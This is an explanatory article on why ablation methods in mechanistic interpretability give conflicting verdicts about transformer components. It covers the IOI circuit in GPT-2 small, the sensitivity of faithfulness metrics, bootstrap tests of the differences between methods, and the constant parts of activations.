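# When ablation methods disagree about a model component: causes and interpretation

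## Ablation methods and what it means for them to disagree

Ablation is a technique for finding out what a part of a trained neural network does. A researcher overwrites the part's output while the network runs and measures how the network's behaviour changes. If a language model can then no longer finish a sentence correctly, the part was presumably involved in finishing it. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the computations inside neural networks.

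Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for a component's output. Researchers have used zeros, averages, and values taken from a run on another input, and the results often conflict. For example, the LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports two ablations of the same attention head. Setting the head's output to zero lowered a feature it seemed to drive by 57%, while setting the output to its average raised the feature by 7%.

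### Components, activations and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position on its own. A component is any part whose output a researcher can overwrite: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the network's internal space found by a separate training procedure. A component's activation is its output on a given input, usually a long vector.

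Components affect one another through the residual stream, a running sum. The usual account of it goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each position the stream starts as a vector that encodes the token and its place in the text. Every head and MLP reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. If $x_i$ is the stream before attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, the stream afterwards is

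$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the accumulated sum into logits. As Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a component can influence any later component, not just the next layer, because each component adds its output to this sum.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can easily ablate one by replacing its term in the sum and running the rest of the forward pass. The effect of the ablation is harder to interpret because later components receive the altered stream and produce different outputs. The change in the model's final output therefore includes both the component's direct contribution and the changes in later components' outputs.

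*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses $M(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ for its output when the value $a$ replaces component $A$'s activation $A(x)$. The effect of an ablation is the average gap in performance between the two. Ablation methods differ in how they choose $a$.

### What to write in

| Method | Value written in place of $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
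| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$, the average over a reference distribution $D$ of inputs |
| Resample ablation | $A(x')$, where $x'$ is a random input from $D$ |
| Gaussian-noise ablation | $A(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution |
| Activation patching | $A(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is an input the researcher has chosen |

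A toy example shows how these methods differ. Suppose a component outputs 6 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, and the current input gives 6. Zero ablation replaces this with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 5. Resample ablation gives 6 or 4 with equal chance, so half the time nothing changes. Patching from the other kind of input always gives 4, and adding noise gives a random value around 6. Zero and mean ablation both remove the information about which kind of input this is, but mean ablation preserves the component's average output. Later components never received 0 or 5 from this component during training, whereas 4 is a normal value but the wrong one for this input.

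Arora, in *The Hittite problem*, similarly compares ablation to a spy tampering with a government's internal mail. The spy can destroy a message or replace it with a routine one, a random old one, or one containing a specific falsehood. The officials may react differently each time, and a missing message may cause confusion that has little to do with what it said.

Li and Janson also distinguish total from partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the input, as with zeros, means and random resampling. Adding noise is partial because the replacement still contains $A(x)$. Patching is usually partial too, because researchers build $x^*$ from $x$ and the two prompts share most of their words.

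Researchers usually add the noise at the start of the network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes adding noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, scaled to three times the embeddings' standard deviation, then restoring one component's original activation and measuring how much this restores the correct answer. The component being tested has its clean value, while the noise affects the activations around it.

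Papers use the names of ablation methods inconsistently. In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing interpretability hypotheses, "resampling ablation" means taking the activation from a randomly selected input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching, where the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, also use the two terms interchangeably. Papers differ on the direction of patching too. Zhang and Nanda copy activations from the original run into the altered one, so a large effect means that the patch restored the original behavior, while Li and Subramani describe copying the other way, so a large effect means that the patch disrupted it.

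Activation patching can go in two directions, called noising and denoising. Both use a counterfactual prompt, which is made to differ from the original in the respect under study. Noising puts an activation from the counterfactual prompt into the run on the original prompt. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into the run on the counterfactual one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric and can identify different components.

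### The standard test case

Many comparisons of ablation methods test GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small is a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. IOI is a narrow task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in detail in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

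Wang and colleagues score the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the score unchanged. Across 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

For counterfactual prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence templates and filled in three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats in these ABC prompts, so no single answer is right. For mean ablation, they averaged over ABC prompts rather than IOI prompts because every IOI prompt contains a repeated name. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that some name has repeated, which is half the solution. They also averaged within each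 template to preserve the sentence's grammar.

The choice of counterfactual prompt changes what an ablation tests. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives a valid IOI prompt whose answer is now "John". An activation from that prompt pushes the model towards "John", while one from an ABC prompt doesn't push it towards either name.

Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads. Such a subset of components and connections, which supposedly carries out a task, is a circuit. When they mean-ablated the heads outside it, 87% of the logit difference survived; this surviving share is a measure of the circuit's faithfulness. The heads fall into seven groups. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9; the count starts from zero.)

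- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy it to the output.
- Backup name movers, eight heads, take over much of that copying when a researcher ablates the name movers.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) write against the name they attend to, and so lower the score of the right answer.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject of the sentence.
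- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Previous-token heads record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it.
- Induction heads use that record to find the earlier "John", and give the S-inhibition heads the same kind of signal as the duplicate-token heads do.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two methods may disagree only about the size of an effect. Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, uses to recall facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The peak effect was two to five times as large when they corrupted the prompt with noise as when they swapped in a different landmark. If one method simply tripled every effect, researchers would still draw the same conclusion about which components matter.

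A disagreement in ranking does change that conclusion. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 components, the attention sublayer and the MLP in each of its 12 layers, and ranked them by importance for factual recall. Zero ablation ranked the first MLP ninth. The same MLP ranked first on their own score, which compares the damage from swapping in another prompt's activation with the damage from zeroing.

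Methods can also disagree in sign, so that a component seems to help under one method and hurt under another. Wang and colleagues had evidence that head 0.10, a fuzzy duplicate-token head, helps with IOI. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, its effect was negative when they used noise but not when they swapped names.

The last kind of disagreement is over whether a component takes part in the task at all, a verdict that depends on a threshold. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Using the probability of the right name as their measure, they detected one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate-token heads with swapped names, and none of the name movers and one of the duplicate-token heads with noise. A head can cross the threshold because its effect shrank by a few per cent, so opposite verdicts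 may reflect a trivial difference in size. The LessWrong results, however, were a fall of 57% and a rise of 7%, which also conflict in sign, and no sensible threshold would reconcile them.

### Nuisance or information?

Some ablation results conflict because one of the ablations is implemented incorrectly. Each attention head produces its own slice of a vector, and an output matrix then mixes the slices before they enter the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's slice before the mixing, which ablates that head, with zeroing the same coordinates afterwards, which instead removes a little of every head's output. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

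Correct methods do not always conflict. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating small sets of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each set associated with a different task domain. Zeroing a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy on that domain by 8.5 percentage points and on other domains by less than one point, and mean and counterfactual ablation gave the same pattern. This is a broad finding about groups of neurons, though, and methods can agree on it while disagreeing about many individual neurons.

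When sound methods conflict, one response is to look for the right method and discard the rest, as Li and Janson do. They hold that a component's importance depends only on how well the model could have done without it. They measure this with optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On their account, any further damage under another total method is an artefact of the replacement value. But researchers who want a best method disagree about which one it is. *Causal scrubbing* favours random resampling over zeros and means. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend counterfactual prompts, and call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation.

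Miller and colleagues doubt that there is one right method, because the ablation partly determines the task. If a researcher zeroes everything outside the IOI circuit, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name. If the researcher uses averages over ABC prompts instead, those averages already lead the model to output a name, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, objected that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a stated distribution, since averages over general web text should have about the same effect as zeros. The reply conceded the point. If anything, the objection strengthens the position, because two experiments that both use "mean ablation" can then require different tasks of the circuit.

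Others go further and treat the gap between methods as a measurement. Guo and colleagues write that the discrepancy over the first MLP is "not generic method noise" and read it as a sign that the MLP carries prompt-specific content. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect patching to match ablations that edit the network's weights, because patching shifts a contrast between inputs while ablation removes a level. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the conventional methods at different points on a single scale of strength.

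*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports how closely the damage from zero ablation correlated with the damage from mean ablation in seven language models. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in five of them, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero. The methods were the same throughout, so the difference must lie in the models or the data. This supports reading at least some conflicts between the methods as facts about a component, but only when the gap is larger than the one a fresh sample of prompts would produce.

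## How large the published disagreements are, and how much is sampling error

Published comparisons of ablation methods range from near-perfect agreement to reversals. To judge a comparison, a researcher needs to know how much the two methods' results differ and how much one method's results vary when only the prompts change.

### Early comparisons

Which method does more damage depends on the network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) describes an experiment on convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The researchers ablated increasing numbers of each network's feature maps (the grids of values its filters produce), setting them either to zero or to their average over the training set. Setting them to zero did significantly less damage.

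People who work on transformers usually expect zero ablation to do more damage than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more "aggressive" method. In its experiments, a circuit needed more components to maintain its performance when everything outside it output zeros than when everything outside it output averages.

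Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two replacement values, Gaussian noise and swapped tokens, and found conflicts in both effect size and detection. They also varied the score (logit difference or probability) and whether they patched one layer or several at once.

### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues then asked how much a single published number depends on such decisions. They list six choices that together define an ablation experiment on a circuit.

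| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, heads with their inputs treated separately, neurons, learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, mean, noise, or an activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Remove original activations from the original run, or restore them in the counterfactual run |
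| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A node is a component, and an edge is the connection from one component to a later one. Ablating a node changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can change one term for a single component without changing it for the others. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

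Miller and colleagues then re-tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated nodes at specific token positions, and 87% of the logit difference remained. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the scores rose substantially. With edges and specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone produced a larger logit difference in favor of the correct name than the full model does. This result worried them most because it came from the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' definition of the circuit as a set of edges at particular positions.

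Other changes lowered the score. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, and the difference was highly significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also consistently lowered the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

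The 26 heads were the same throughout, so a score of 87% reflects both the circuit and one particular set of choices. Miller and colleagues point out that different scores might also have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges, and so to describe a different algorithm.

The result of mean ablation also depends on how many prompts the mean is taken over. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven ABC prompts per template, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. A likely reason is that a small average still contains random variation from the individual prompts. If one prompt's activation varies around the true mean with variance $\sigma^2$, an average over $n$ independent prompts has variance $\sigma^2/n$. At $n = 1$, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation, which gave the lower scores. Two laboratories that both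 mean-ablate over ABC prompts can therefore get different results because one used fewer prompts.

### Repeating an experiment with a second method

Two papers from 2026 check a finding by repeating the experiment with a different ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains a random sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model, 75 in all. Their algorithm removes an edge if resample-ablating it barely changes the model's output.

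Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, which could mean that the edges are specialized. To test this, the researchers started with the core of edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found only in one frequency band's circuits. They ablated all other edges and measured how much the added edges raised accuracy on that band and on the rest. Specialized edges should raise accuracy more on their own band. The table gives this difference in percentage points, calculated from the reported gains.

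| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Under resampling, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). Under zero ablation, it almost disappeared, and in two models it reversed slightly. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093). Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from the resampling procedure rather than real specialization.

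The zero-ablation results are weaker support for this than they seem. When the researchers zeroed the remaining edges, the three largest models fell to near chance, and adding a band's own edges raised accuracy by less than half a point. These models could no longer do the task, so they couldn't show an advantage of any kind. In the smallest model, the added edges lowered accuracy on every band. Only Pythia-160m gives a clear result, with the edges raising accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others.

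The mean-ablation results are even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. In the three largest models, the estimated advantage is two to four times as large as under resampling, but it is not statistically significant because it varies more from circuit to circuit. The shared core also stops working under mean ablation in these models, so the gains start from a baseline near zero. Showing that the two methods disagree requires testing the difference between their results, even when only one result is significant.

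The same experiments give a second reason for caution when comparing node and edge scores. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the shared core's own edges, accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing connection of the components where those edges start, it was between 51% and 99%. Testing edges lowered the score here but raised it for the IOI circuit, so apparently no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

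Li and Subramani got nearly the same result with two ablation methods. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and tested whether ablating a task's own circuit hurts that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific. The main experiments replaced activations with zeros, and the repeat experiments used averages over each task's counterfactual prompts.

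Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neuron circuits, depending on which of two algorithms had found the circuit. With the first algorithm, zeroing a task's own head-and-block circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits did, and the difference under mean ablation was 1.6 points. For neuron circuits the differences were 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation, so the contrast between the two kinds of circuit holds with either replacement value.

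Small gaps in the same experiment do change with the ablation method, sometimes even in sign. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap for head-and-block circuits was −0.6 points under zero ablation and 2.9 under mean ablation. In Qwen3-4B it shrank from 2.7 to 0.4. Li and Subramani measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts per task, and an accuracy near 50% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over six tasks reduces the error, but these changes are still too small to support a conclusion. Li and Subramani call the correlations between such near-zero gaps uninformative. A few differences look more serious. For neuron circuits from the second algorithm, the excess damage from ablating the circuit rather than a random set of the same size was 48% and 49% of the original accuracy in the two Llama models under zero ablation, and 39% and 36% under mean ablation.

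Rankings of interpretability methods also depend on the choice of ablation. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a procedure that orders a model's components by importance, and tested it on a public benchmark that keeps the top-ranked components intact and patches all the others with activations from a counterfactual prompt. The procedure scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, so a method whose circuits always matched the full model would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' faithfulness was often several times that of the full model.

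The benchmark scores every ranking of components by patching, and many of the methods it compares also rely on the same comparison of two prompts. A common formula multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts by a gradient. A component that outputs the same thing on both prompts therefore scores zero, even if the model depends heavily on that output. Patching leaves such an output unchanged, while zeroing removes it. The benchmark's ranking of methods therefore holds for patching but may not hold for other ablations.

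### Cases of agreement

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares circuits for string-editing operations under zero and mean ablation. Some operations are unary and act on one string, for instance by reversing it, while others are binary and combine two strings. The two ablations gave circuits of similar size, unlike in the experiment where zero ablation required more components. They also ranked the operations by circuit size in the same order, except that two adjacent operations swapped places. Under both ablations, the circuits for unary operations overlapped more with one another than those for binary operations did.

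The two ablations did not find identical circuits. Their circuits overlapped more for binary operations than for unary ones, whose circuits take up a smaller share of the model. Circuit size may explain part of this difference, since larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 80% of a model's components share about two-thirds of the components that appear in either, compared with about a ninth if each contains 20%.

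Zero and mean ablation can also agree outside language models. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found little difference between the two in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Such cases are evidence against expecting the two methods to conflict as a rule.

### How much results change when only the prompts change

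Two circuits can differ even if the same method produced both. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first patched single edges in GPT-2 small and recorded each edge's exact effect on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect.

With an average over 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be about 5% of the effect. But exact patching is slow, so most circuit-finding algorithms estimate each effect from gradients. For one common algorithm of this kind, the standard deviation of its estimates often exceeded their average. The algorithm keeps only the edges with the highest scores, so a slight change in score can move an edge in or out of the circuit.

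Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap to measure how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They drew prompts from a dataset at random with replacement and reran the whole circuit search, 100 times for each of three tasks and three models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.561 across the bootstrap samples, 0.790 when they generated new datasets instead, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8.

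Méloux and colleagues ran the same circuit search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with mean ablation and with patching. For subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), the two circuits had an overlap of 0.960. For a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, the overlap was 0.571, about the same as the average overlap between bootstrap samples.

The mean-ablation circuit had 28 edges and the patching circuit had 16. The overlap of 0.571 equals 16 divided by 28, so every edge that patching selected was also in the mean-ablation circuit, and the methods disagreed only about how many edges to include. Two versions of mean ablation disagreed more. Taking a separate average at each token position produced a circuit of 33 edges, which had only 14 edges in common with the 28-edge circuit, an overlap of 0.298.

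Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band of tokens. The average overlap between these circuits fell from 0.795 in their smallest model to 0.385 in their largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands fell from 0.763 to 0.366, so circuits from the same band differed nearly as much as circuits from different bands. The circuits' accuracy was far more stable than their contents. A circuit from one extraction was 99% to 102% as accurate on another extraction's prompts as on its own.

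Differences between two lists of important edges are poor evidence that ablation methods conflict. The overlap between a zero-ablation circuit and a mean-ablation circuit is hard to interpret without knowing how much two mean-ablation circuits from different prompts overlap. Comparing measured effects is usually better than comparing circuit membership, because membership depends on a threshold.

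Better estimates could remove some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit using each. Like the usual algorithm, their search method uses gradients, but it weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step between the two prompts. Its circuits overlapped across the samples at least as much as the usual algorithm's, and often more.

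Other variation reflects real differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues also searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within a group but almost not at all between groups. A larger sample from the same mixture of templates would estimate the average more precisely, but the average would describe neither group well. Two studies that use different mixtures can therefore reach different conclusions about a component even if neither contains a mistake, and the disagreement may be wrongly attributed to the ablation method.

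### Single prompts and ratios

Miller and colleagues measured faithfulness on individual IOI prompts and found that it varied widely even with the method held fixed. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Faithfulness was systematically higher on prompts in which the repeated name comes first than on those in which it comes second. They interpret the spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

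Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's behavior divided by the full model's behavior. When the full model hardly prefers one answer to the other, the denominator is close to zero, so a small absolute error becomes a huge percentage. They found that the worst scores tend to occur on prompts where the full model's behavior is weak. This explains the outliers well, but it is less convincing for the middle half of the prompts, because a few tiny denominators barely affect the quartiles.

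Ratio scores also depend on how they are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 90% (1.85/2.05), while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 80% and 500%, gives 290%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages to get their 87%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores on the same circuit. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same ablation only because they averaged differently. Dividing the averages is usually safer because a single prompt with a tiny denominator can't dominate the result.

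### Testing the difference between two methods

To find out whether two ablations really disagree about a component, a researcher can run both on the same prompts and study the difference prompt by prompt. Let $e_i^A$ be the effect on prompt $i$ under method $A$ and $e_i^B$ the effect under method $B$. For $N$ prompts, the differences and their average are

$$d_i = e_i^A - e_i^B, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

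A paired bootstrap estimates how much $\bar d$ would vary with other prompts of the same kind:

1. Draw $N$ prompts from the original $N$ with replacement, always keeping a prompt's two effects together.
2. Calculate $\bar d$ for this sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. What remains is an approximate 95% interval for the difference.

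If the interval excludes zero, the two methods differ by more than the choice of prompts would explain. The same procedure works for a ratio such as faithfulness, with the researcher recalculating both ratios in every sample and subtracting one from the other.

Pairing matters because a prompt on which a component does a lot tends to show a large effect under both methods. If the effects have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, then

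$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{N}.$$

Suppose that the average effect is 1.0 under one method and 1.1 under the other, both standard deviations are 0.5, the correlation is 0.9, and there are 100 prompts. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.022, so the difference of 0.1 is more than four standard errors from zero. A researcher who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 0.071 and could mistake the difference for sampling error. Comparing separate 95% intervals could lead to the same mistake, because they overlap: one runs from about 0.9 to 1.1 and the other from about 1.0 to 1.2.

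The bootstrap has to repeat every random step. For mean ablation, that includes drawing a new set of reference prompts. For resample ablation, it includes drawing new replacement activations or averaging over many of them for each prompt. Prompts from the same template are not independent. IOI has 15 templates, so a thousand prompts may amount to little more than 15 separate cases if the effect depends mainly on the template. Drawing whole templates with replacement gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

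Testing many components also produces false alarms. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If two ablations differed only by sampling error, testing each head at the 5% level would still flag about seven as disagreements. Bayat Makou et al. and Arora et al. both use standard corrections for multiple testing, but for other comparisons.

The right test depends on the kind of disagreement. With enough prompts, almost any difference in size becomes statistically significant, even an unimportant one. If the methods disagree about ranking, the researcher should rank the components again in each bootstrap sample and check how often the two methods still put them in opposite orders. If they disagree about sign, one effect's interval should lie entirely above zero and the other's entirely below. A 7% rise under one method doesn't contradict a 57% fall under another if the rise could easily have been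 zero, though the two effects may still differ greatly in size. If one method detects a component and the other misses it, the researcher should test the difference between the two effects. For the Pythia models, that would mean subtracting each circuit's own-band advantage under mean ablation from its advantage under resampling, and testing whether the result differs from zero.

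## Zero against mean ablation: the constant part of an activation

Suppose zeroing a component damages a model, mean-ablating it barely does, and the difference is larger than sampling error. The component may be outputting something that the model needs on every prompt and that hardly changes between prompts. Mean ablation would preserve such an output, whereas zeroing would delete it.

### Mean plus deviation

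Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, write the output of head $h$ at token position $t$ on input $x$ as

$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x).$$

Here $\mu_{h,t}$ is the head's average output over prompts, and $\delta_{h,t}(x)$ is the difference between its output on this input and that average. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_{h,t}(x)$. The two ablations are therefore nearly the same if $\mu_{h,t}$ is close to zero. This fits the finding that they agreed least in GPT-2, where average activations are often well away from zero.

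The component from the earlier toy example outputs 4 or 6 with equal chance, so its mean is 5 and its deviation from the mean is −1 or +1. Suppose the model simply adds the component's output to its own.

| Component's output | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | +1 |
| 6 | −6 | −1 |
| Average | −5 | 0 |

Zeroing lowers the model's output by 5 on average, while mean ablation moves it by 1 in one direction or the other. Both results are correct, because zeroing measures how much of the model's output comes from the component, and mean ablation measures how much of the difference in output between inputs comes from it. An engineer who wants to delete the component needs the zeroing result, while a researcher who wants to know how the model tells the two kinds of input apart needs the mean ablation result.

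The average of 0 under mean ablation is misleading, because the component does affect every single output. Signed changes cancel here, but squared changes do not:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a(x)\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta(x)\|^2,$$

or 26 = 25 + 1 in the example.

The constant part of an activation tends to cancel when the metric is the average logit difference. A head in the IOI task might always push "Mary" up relative to "John". This raises the logit difference when "Mary" is the right answer and lowers it by the same amount when "John" is. If each name is right equally often, the head's constant output, however large, makes no direct contribution to the average. A gap between zero and mean ablation on this metric must therefore come mostly from later components that respond to the constant.

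The decomposition is less informative for components that usually output zero. If a feature is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Zeroing the feature leaves its value unchanged on most inputs, while mean ablation changes it on all of them. This could be why replacing activations with zeros did less damage than replacing them with averages in the convolutional networks described earlier, since feature maps there are often zero over much of an image.

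### Constants in trained models

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation for IOI partly because later components might rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias term, meaning a constant added regardless of the input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* uses the same idea to shrink models. Zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it, while mean-ablating it is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed vector added to the residual stream.

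Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They overwrote single numbers in the residual stream instead of a component's whole output, but the same reasoning applies. In LLaMA2-7B, on a short prompt, up to four of the roughly 40,000 numbers at a given layer are far larger than the rest. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. These very large numbers occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

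When Sun and colleagues set the four numbers to zero, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) became infinite, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the numbers to their averages instead, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. They also found that the constants affect later attention heads. These heads attend heavily to the tokens with the huge values and copy almost the same vector from them to every position, so each head in effect adds a constant.

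However, a model doesn't always need its large constants. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
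| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |

Replacing the values with their average did no harm in any of the five models, so the values are effectively constant in all of them. Only zeroing the values shows which models depend on them, and that dependence ranges from none to complete. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates the models that depend on the values from those that don't.

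Mean ablation alone therefore can't establish that a component works as a bias. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies a transformer that continues sequences in which each term is a linear function of the previous one plus a constant. Mean-ablating the first layer's heads raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper interprets the layer as adding something like a bias, but mean-ablating heads that do nothing useful would also barely change the error.

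In other cases the constant hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Zeroing these heads reduced performance by 40.6%, and mean-ablating them reduced it by 36.3%. Each figure varied by about six points between random subsets of the data. Nearly all the damage came from losing the part of the heads' output that varies with the input.

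### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not the other

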